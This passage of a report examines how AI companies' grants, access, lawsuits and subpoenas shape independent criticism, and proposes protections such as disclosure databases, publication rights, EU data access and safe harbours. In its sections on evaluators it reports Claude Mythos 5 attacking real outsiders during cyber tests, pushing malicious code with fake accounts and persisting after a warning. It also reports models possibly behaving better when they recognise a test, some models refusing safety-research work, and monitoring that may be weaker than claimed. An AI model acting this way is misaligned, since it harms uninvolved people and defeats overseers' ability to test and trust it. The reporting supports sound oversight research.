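Edelson said the closures also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through her project, according to the Knight Institute. This is the strongest evidence here that criticizing a platform can lead to someone losing access she already has. Facebook may have been punishing the method rather than the findings, but it took away tools she had permission to use, and a researcher deciding whether to annoy a platform would notice that.

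Critics can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their criticism. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. That is about $500,000 a year, more than most academic grants could cover. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't suggest that X chose these researchers for their opinions.

Most criticism of AI models requires only an ordinary customer account, but companies can close those accounts too. In January 2024 the film artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Midjourney, an image generator, had banned Southen after he showed that it would produce near-copies of scenes from well-known films.

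### Legal action against outsiders

In 2023 X sued a critic, the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, for breaking the site's terms. The center had drawn partly on scraped data for its published reports about hateful and false posts that X left up. According to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*, X said the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars, and that its legal claims were about "data security".

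In March 2024, a federal judge dismissed X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate under a Californian law against suits that punish people for speaking on public issues. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported the centre in court, quotes him as writing that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed, and the appeal judges heard the case on 30 September 2026. They seemed sceptical of X's arguments, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, but had not ruled as of the last status update in the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*.

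This is the best-documented retaliation among these cases, because a court has ruled on the suit's purpose. The centre has won so far, but has had to defend itself for more than three years. Suppose a freelance critic thinks an article has a 2% chance of prompting a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 to fight. Her expected legal cost is $10,000, for an article that may earn her a few hundred dollars. She might be wise to drop the article even if she were certain to win in court.

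In 2025, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure. OpenAI used the case to issue subpoenas, or legal demands, for documents from groups that had criticised it. At least seven non-profits received them, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

One was Encode, a group with three full-time employees that had campaigned for SB 53, a California AI safety law. A sheriff's deputy served its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena of his own as he and his wife sat down to dinner. It asked for all his private communications about SB 53. Calvin went public after the governor signed the law, and accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) also describes the demand sent to Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project,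 which monitors AI companies. Johnston said it amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were funding or working with Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also said OpenAI was not suing Encode and that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena is standard. He said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested how to fit it with other standards. Calvin thinks one of those suggestions could have exempted OpenAI from the law's main requirements.

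Encode's brief gave OpenAI a reasonable basis for asking about Musk's money, but a much weaker one for demanding a lawyer's private messages about a state law. Whatever OpenAI intended, the demands were expensive for very small organisations. Johnston says insurers then refused to cover him, and a one-man group without insurance has to treat even a small chance of a lawsuit as a serious danger.

Encode replied that it had no funding from Musk and would not hand anything over. By October 2025, it had heard nothing further. A jury later threw out Musk's lawsuit, as PBS News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* mentions.

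None of these groups is known to have lost OpenAI funding or access, so the subpoenas are evidence of pressure on outsiders. But they may also affect people who hope for the company's support. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the reasons charity leaders are uneasy about the foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the company. A charity that might apply for a grant has a reason to stay out of future arguments over regulation.

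Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also gave a rare public acknowledgement of the fear that speaking out could damage a career. He began a post on X criticising the subpoenas with the words "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career". Others may have seen the same risk and said nothing.

### Criticism without a penalty

Companies also tolerate a good deal of criticism. OpenAI held a Forum event named after a critical paper by Santurkar and colleagues. Meta let some longtime critics join its 2020 election studies and held back its early publicity when the two lead academics objected.

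These examples show that critics can keep working with a company, but their criticism was fairly safe. The paper in OpenAI's case was about the company's models, and the objection to Meta was private. When the Sora artists publicly attacked OpenAI's conduct, the company paused access for every tester. But the artists had also let strangers use an unreleased product, which almost any company would have stopped.

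No AI company in these disputes took back a grant, a fellowship or usage data because a participant had published criticism of it. Such penalties may be rare because the companies are tolerant, or because few participants have yet published anything that would test their tolerance. A good test would be whether a grant-holder who published a damaging account of her sponsor's lobbying could win a second grant. Even then, if the company turned her down, it could say that other proposals were better, and she would have no way to check.

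## Criticism produced by people with access

Some outsiders have published serious criticism of AI companies that they couldn't have written without the companies' help. Most work for evaluators, organisations that test AI models or check companies' safety claims. Their work in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that access can widen scrutiny. Unlike the fellows' papers, some of it criticises what a company does as well as how its models behave.

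### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Every three to six months Anthropic reports on the dangers its models pose. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is about misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of this causing a catastrophe was low, for three main reasons:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm without anyone noticing.
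- They are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and that Anthropic has missed.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and described their review as fairly lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

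The disagreement will matter more as models improve. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, the ability to do great harm secretly, and a failure of monitoring. To use invented numbers, Anthropic might put the chances at 5%, 1% and 20%, which multiply to 1 in 10,000. A sceptic who puts the first and last at 30% and 60% gets about 1 in 560, which is still fairly low. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to do the harm, Anthropic's figure rises to 0.5% and the sceptic's to 9%. Two people can therefore agree that this year's models pose little risk, because the models are unlikely to be able to do the harm, and still disagree about next year's.

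The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody could have made this criticism of Anthropic's conduct from the public version, and readers still don't know what the examples were.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions. Under a strict reading of the definition used here, the review still wasn't independent criticism, because the company controlled whether it appeared. Anthropic's decision not to use its veto is also weak evidence that it tolerates criticism. Blocking a review by a well-known evaluator would have been embarrassing, and if Anthropic had ever quietly blocked a harsher one, the public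 might not have heard about it.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without its redactions, so the reviewers could see what the public could not. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to resemble the second. Outsiders who read a report only after publication rarely get a chance to improve it.

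### Deeper access and more redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR what it called "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR published two assessments on 5 November, both about the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This comes close to questioning whether Anthropic was applying its safety policy correctly, which is a more awkward question than whether a model cheats on a test.

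METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how deeper access can limit what a critic publishes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and say whether a finding depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

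Nothing was removed from the review that Anthropic could veto, while the review based on much deeper access lost most of its best evidence. METR's employees saw more commercial secrets in November, so there was more to remove. But readers can't check a conclusion when its evidence is missing, even if the people who drew it were honest.

Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Her example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, which involved OpenAI's models. METR didn't release its prompts or code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the events about as well as she can. The same can't be said of the November assessment of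 Anthropic. METR had done better earlier in the year with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what that report noted.

Access can also reveal problems before the evaluator has written anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, staff preparing transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might have found the fourth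 incident anyway, although its first search had not.

### Who pays METR?

METR has said that it takes no funding from AI companies, although it uses free credits for their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The credits are a smaller concern, because METR could pay for ordinary use of released models if a company stopped providing credits. Access such as a desk at Anthropic or an unredacted risk report is a larger concern, because only the company itself can grant it.

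Working with four companies may give METR's independence some protection. In the study of FDA committees, members with ties to several competing companies voted much like members with none. If Anthropic shut METR out, METR could still examine OpenAI and Google, though it would know that both had noticed the exclusion.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic also says it "may fund third-party evaluations". One of its new evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm that agreed in December 2025 to help its clients adopt Claude. A firm that earns money when businesses buy Claude has more reason than METR to soften its criticism.

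### The UK institute's test of Claude

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), so it doesn't need companies' money. But it does need them to voluntarily let it test their models, sometimes before release or with safeguards switched off.

In late July 2026 AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated hacking exercises. To find out what the models were capable of, it gave them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed a week later that some of the models had acted against real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models went beyond the permitted scope in 10 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's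 Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer was not involved in the test. It then used fake accounts to press for approval, and continued after someone pointed out that the code was malicious. The developer never accepted the code, and AISI found no actual harm.

AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis on 23 October. AISI had an interest in blaming the model, because it had left internet access on and, in some exercises, mistakenly put the intended route to a solution off-limits. Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test, but its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that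 newer ones behaved much better.

Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why the newer models were more careful. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped. AISI couldn't rule out that the models had recognised a test, which they said more often than older models did. It also replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. If AISI's suspicion is right, the improvement might disappear outside tests. Anthropic's customers would want to know that, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer its own explanation.

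An ordinary customer couldn't have run this test, because the models Anthropic sells to the public have the safeguards on. AISI doesn't seem to have singled out one company. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI also publishes results that companies like. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, though some models, including an unreleased version of Claude, often refused to do the work.

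All of this criticism is about models. AISI has published little about how companies' managers behave or whether the companies should be allowed to continue. Public funding removes the pressure that comes with taking companies' money, but it may add pressure from the British government, which wants AI companies to invest in the country.

### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. It didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December OpenAI said that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day.

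Few people noticed that OpenAI had funded Epoch's math problems until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong complained that mathematicians who had written them hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, then explained that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and had made only a verbal promise not to train on them.

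There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. The harm was that people judging a startling score didn't know that the company being tested had commissioned the test and could see most of the answers. Some of the mathematicians might also have refused to take part if they had known this.

Epoch's work for OpenAI doesn't seem to have softened its next result for o3. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%, much lower than OpenAI's figure. OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false.

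OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath therefore doesn't seem to have led Epoch to treat o3 favourably. But a test score can't show whether the funding made Epoch less willing to criticise OpenAI's conduct. The one clear restraint did concern conduct, since the contract stopped Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role.

### Shared staff and donors

In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that includes METR, published an open letter about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside AI companies as METR's team does at Anthropic. One of the letter's conditions for such work is that companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

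Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of social media research, doubts that the Forum's own members meet this condition. He argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that those charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. Many of the charities belong to the effective altruism movement.

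His named examples are based on the organisations' own staff pages. METR lists Rajiv Dattani as a board member and former chief operating officer, and he was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and has worked for a philanthropy linked to effective altruism. METR has disclosed closer ties than these. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, which handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship.

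The donor links are real too. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and invested early in Anthropic. He has since moved his stake into a charitable vehicle. Bak-Coleman expected people to cite such transfers in reply, and says he objects to the structure, whatever individuals have done with their shares. He has a point, because a charity that plans to spend the proceeds of Anthropic shares still gains when the price rises.

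A map of connections can't show what effect they have. Hedley, whose career looks like a revolving door, helped lead a public campaign in 2025 to stop OpenAI's restructuring, the Associated Press reported. His years inside the company probably made him a better critic. The map also gives little weight to more ordinary conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman mentions the Center for Democracy and Technology as a Forum member outside the effective altruism network, but it has long taken donations from large technology companies, including Google and Meta.

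Evaluators mainly respond by disclosing their ties and letting people judge the work. Under METR's policy, staff should imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies that test to METR and thinks many people would have materially less trust. Cotra's answer is better, because readers who can see the evidence don't need to trust the evaluator's friends, but it works less well when the company redacts most of that evidence.

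Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few people, depends on Anthropic's permission for access, and has staff whose close personal ties to the company would probably disqualify them under the rules for financial auditors. This is a fair objection to treating METR as a regulator. But it is a less persuasive reason to ignore METR's findings, since someone trying to protect Anthropic would hardly call its main safety report "far from adequate".

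METR and Anthropic largely agree about which dangers matter, and both worry about AI escaping human control. A trade union or a publisher given the same access would ask about very different things. If Anthropic chooses evaluators who share its priorities, it can get severe criticism on those subjects and very little on others. This effect is much like industrial selection.

### What critics find without access

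Critics have learned about other subjects without any company's help. In autumn 2026, for example, somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, which critics would not have obtained through a grant or fellowship. The bill would have replaced much of state AI law with federal rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and he wasn't sure it was better than no law at all.

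Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, included the bill in a list of nine things that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. The list also included a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, rather than "misaligned goals", for Claude's hacking of outsiders. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin at length. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the bill, the letter and one other item better, and defended the rest as ordinary business or necessary flexibility. Amodei also wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size weren't harshly criticised almost every day.

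Policy criticism can take even fewer resources. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) relies largely on public interviews and required no data from Anthropic. So8res argues that people who believe their technology might kill everyone have a duty to do all they can to change the circumstances that push them to build it, and that Anthropic isn't doing so.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over information it would not offer researchers. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, under oath. The transcript, public since late 2025, shows that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, of "a consistent pattern of lying". In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. That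 is 80 times as many as each team's sample in Anthropic's usage-data pilot, and the publishers' experts could examine the conversations directly. But court orders usually keep such material confidential, and the lawyers will search it for copied articles rather than signs that users were in distress.

| Route | Model criticism | Conduct criticism | Policy criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Doubts that current methods would detect misalignment | Weak monitoring; a threshold perhaps already crossed | Little |
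| AISI's tests | Attacks on real targets; possible awareness of tests | Little | Little |
| Public interface tests | False election information; near-copies of film scenes | Little, except how the company responds | Some, by showing a harm exists |
| Leaks and public records | Little | Lobbying; misleading statements | The contents of a draft law |
| Lawsuits | Evidence about the harm at issue | Internal memos and testimony | Some, through the remedies people seek |

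The outside routes also have large gaps. Nobody testing a chatbot through its public interface could have found the weak monitoring, and the person who leaked the bill chose what to leak and when. Outsiders can misread what they get because nobody at the company has to explain it.

The routes work best when critics combine them. Calvin could challenge Anthropic's letter to Congress partly because Anthropic and its testers had already published details of what Claude had done. AISI and METR supplied much of the evidence about the models. People with no access to lose were freer to ask whether the company had described that evidence honestly to legislators.

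## Rules that could protect independence

The people who criticise AI companies most freely often have no funding or access to lose, but they see less than insiders do. Some rules could give insiders some of the same freedom. Most come from medicine, pollution research or computer security, where people have had time to find out how the rules fail.

### Disclosure

Disclosure warns readers of a sponsor's influence, so they can trust the researcher a bit less, but it doesn't remove that influence. The warning works only if researchers declare their ties, and readers notice and adjust their trust by roughly the right amount.

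The study of social media papers in leading journals showed that researchers often fail to declare their ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who had received funding or fellowships from the company, while only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledge its money. The comparison is rough, because some of these people may have published nothing relevant and others may have written several papers. The team also found authors who reported company funding and then declared no competing interests. It suspects that most of them thought the money was irrelevant. The team wants journals to share a database of ties and to retract papers whose authors hide their ties.

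American law requires drug and device companies to report nearly every payment they make to doctors, so a doctor can't leave out a payment she considers unimportant. Companies have had to record these payments since August 2013, and since 2014 anyone has been able to look up a doctor by name in the government's Open Payments database.

Few patients check the database, though. Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed American adults for *Public Awareness of and Contact with Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments* (2017) and looked up their doctors in the database. About 65% had recently seen a doctor who took industry money, but only 5% knew whether their own doctor did. Some of the same researchers later found that patients' trust in their doctors fell after the database opened, even when those doctors had taken no industry money.

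Disclosure may still change how doctors behave. In *Let the Sunshine In* (2020), Guo, Sriram and Manchanda studied an earlier disclosure law in Massachusetts and found that doctors there subsequently prescribed less in three heavily marketed drug classes than doctors in neighbouring states. The researchers think the doctors were monitoring themselves more closely. However, the law also restricted gifts, so disclosure may not explain the whole difference.

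The database has probably been most useful to researchers, who couldn't have linked cheap lunches to prescriptions without the companies' reports. A similar database for AI would list everyone who receives money, credits, data or early access from a company, and how much each person gets. Researchers could then check whether people's published views changed after they joined a programme. Voluntary lists would be less useful. Coca-Cola's list, for example, left out most of the authors whose articles acknowledged its money.

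Even when readers notice a disclosure, they may not know how to use it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this by asking volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar they had seen only briefly. Each volunteer got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. The researchers paid the volunteers for accurate guesses, and paid some advisers when the volunteers' guesses were accurate and others when they were high.

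Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know this, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they guessed less accurately and earned less than those who hadn't been told. The advisers may have felt that being honest about their pay entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have expected the guessers to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate.

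An academic with a reputation to protect is less free to exaggerate than an anonymous volunteer who will never meet the guesser again. The volunteers also couldn't refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that the prospect of disclosure made advisers more likely to avoid a conflict when they could. Some AI researchers might likewise refuse a small grant if they had to mention it in every interview.

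Like the FTC's rule for paid promoters, disclosure by researchers also does nothing about criticism that they decide not to publish.

### Money held at arm's length

Sponsors can also let someone else choose which researchers and questions to fund. A company then can't fund only the labs whose methods suit it, and a critic has less reason to fear losing her next grant.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry each provide half of its core funding. One committee of scientists commissions the research. A separate committee, which plays no part in choosing the studies, reviews the results and publishes its comments with them. Neither sponsor can stop the institute from publishing.

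The Health Effects Institute's independence mattered in a dispute over soot. In 1993 a Harvard team reported that death rates were 26% higher in the dirtiest of six American cities than in the cleanest. The EPA relied partly on this finding when it set stricter limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups attacked the research and demanded the raw data, which Harvard had promised participants it would keep confidential. Harvard gave the data to the institute, which got half its money from carmakers, and the institute hired an outside team to repeat the analysis. In 2000 that team confirmed the main result, which strengthened the case for limits that many companies opposed.

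The institute is strong partly because its two main sponsors often want different answers. A carmaker would prefer to hear that exhaust fumes are harmless, while a regulator that has just restricted them would prefer to hear that they are deadly. Both benefit if the other side believes the research. But the sponsors can still cut their contributions, and the institute studies pollution, not how carmakers lobby. It protects research on a product's effects, the equivalent of criticism of AI models, much better than it protects criticism of companies' conduct.

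The nearest equivalent in AI is the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered the grants at first, but it seems to have closed in 2025, which left the Forum to run the fund itself.

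Pooling the money should make grant-holders less worried about annoying any one company. But the companies share an interest in avoiding strict regulation, and no government with different interests provides half the funding. The fund has concentrated on technical subjects such as biological risks, cybersecurity and the testing of AI agents, so it is unlikely to support research on the Forum's members.

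The fund is also small. Its original $10 million is 5% of the $200 million Anthropic has promised for research on AI and the economy. If Anthropic gave a tenth of that $200 million to an independent body that could choose any topic, the body could fund more than 300 projects at $60,000 each, which is too small for Anthropic's own fund. Some of these projects might be bad, and a few would probably be about Anthropic.

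### The right to publish

Researchers also need a right to publish what they find. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, learned this after a drug company paid her to compare its thyroid medicine, Synthroid, with cheaper rivals. The company presumably expected Synthroid to prove better, but Dong found that the drugs were equivalent. A medical journal accepted her paper and planned to print it in January 1995. But her contract required the company's written consent to publish, and the company refused. The university's lawyers told her they wouldn't defend her if the company sued, so she withdrew the paper, which didn't appear until 1997.

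A good contract would limit the company to a short list of permitted objections and set a deadline for raising them. Anthropic's usage-data agreement met the first condition fairly well by limiting the company's review to four subjects. METR had no such protection when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers companies whose general-purpose models could pose the most serious risks. It normally allows them to delay or block publication of an outside evaluator's findings for no more than 30 business days after learning of them. They can take longer if that is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would make the danger materially worse.

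Thirty business days, or six weeks, is enough time to fix many faults, but a legislature could also vote on a bill in that time without knowing about a fault that an evaluator has already found. A contract could therefore treat the existence of a fault differently from the details needed to reproduce it. For example, the evaluator could announce at once that a model gives dangerous advice about poisons, but withhold the prompts that produce it until the company has dealt with them.

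A right to publish isn't much use if the sponsor has already shaped the study. Meta couldn't block its election papers over their findings, but researchers needed its approval for every experimental design. A researcher who has the right to publish may also decide not to.

Public registration would help reveal studies that researchers start but never publish. A researcher would record her question and methods before seeing any results, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. If researchers registered 20 studies of a chatbot and published only 12, outsiders could ask what happened to the other eight. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest registration, together with independent ethical review, for companies' own research on people. They point out that a company can cheat by looking at its data first and registering only the studies it expects to go well. Unfinished studies also usually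 have innocent explanations. But a register would give some evidence about when researchers stay silent, which is otherwise almost impossible to study.

### Access required by law

All of these rules work only if a company agrees to give the researcher access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, may require it to do so. The article applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before the DSA, researchers depended on whatever the platforms offered voluntarily, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

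The European Commission (2025) describes two ways for researchers to request data from platforms. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask for data that is already public. To request private data, they must become "vetted researchers", which requires them to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who is funding the project, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data and that their project concerns a serious risk to society in the EU or a platform's efforts to reduce one.

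A request for private data goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, either in her own country or in the one where the platform is based.
2. The coordinator in the platform's country decides whether she meets the conditions.
3. If she does, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative.
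5. The coordinator decides whether to accept the changes.

This removes several of the influences that companies have in voluntary schemes. The platform doesn't choose the researcher or her question, and it can't lawfully refuse her next request because it disliked her last paper. The data can also include the results of tests on new features, which the Commission's detailed rules mention, so a researcher might learn that a platform had tested a safer design and rejected it.

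The system has been slow to produce results since it opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and some concerned the platforms' AI features. A Commission official said in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained access.

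*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes a research team's application for TikTok data, submitted on the first day. Two of the team's members had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Nearly four months later, the Irish coordinator told the team that it had failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, it had not said enough about its independence from commercial interests. That seems to have been a fault in the application rather than a finding that a company controlled the team. If a team with this experience failed most of the conditions, a doctoral student applying alone would probably struggle.

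The early numbers may improve once the coordinators publish more guidance and decide some cases. The Commission has also shown that it will enforce the public-data route. Its first DSA fine, against X, was partly for breaking those rules. A harder problem is that platforms still supply the data, so Article 40 alone wouldn't have revealed that Facebook's dataset was missing half the American users. Platforms do have to publish catalogues of the data they hold, which should help researchers who don't know what to ask for.

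No law seems to give outside researchers similar access to AI developers' systems in general, but Article 40 now covers part of OpenAI's. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first time it had brought an AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that OpenAI has four months to comply, so its duties start around the end of December.

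The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI counts 159.1 million search users in the EU, but search is only part of what ChatGPT is used for, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. A vetted researcher might ask how many people used the search function to find out how to vote, and what answers they got. A researcher studying people who confide in ChatGPT about depression might have no right to the data if those conversations didn't involve a web search. The designation also doesn't cover Claude or Google's Gemini chatbot.

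The Code of Practice goes further on access to models. Companies that follow its safety chapter have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to do this for a model that is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can more easily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

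However, the Code lets companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators, as long as they publish them. It gives evaluators access to models but not to records of how people use them. Lawmakers could make some of those records available without any company's help. Nicholas recommends protecting researchers who build tools that let users donate their own chat histories, even if the company hasn't authorised the tool. Such a law would have helped the New York University researchers whose accounts Facebook closed.

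### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test its product in good faith. Many companies have made such promises to computer security researchers for years. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending them to AI. Its 23 authors included Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned.

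"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) reported that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of the research needed to find faults, such as getting round a model's safeguards. To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts used for public-interest research. In informal discussions, the authors and their colleagues also described researchers who chose less dangerous attacks to study because they were unsure how companies would react. These discussions weren't a representative sample, as the authors acknowledge, and they left out anyone who gave up the research altogether.

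The proposal consists of a legal promise and a technical one. The company promises not to sue a researcher who follows its published rules, which would require her to respect users' privacy and report faults promptly. She might have to keep details of the faults confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company also promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise her account, and to restore it after a mistaken penalty.

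Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 2,000 questions about self-harm, and an automatic filter closes her account. She appeals and shows that she reported the faults she found and harmed nobody, so the company has to restore her account. Someone who wanted the answers to do harm couldn't show this. Universities could also vouch for researchers beforehand so the filter wouldn't close their accounts.

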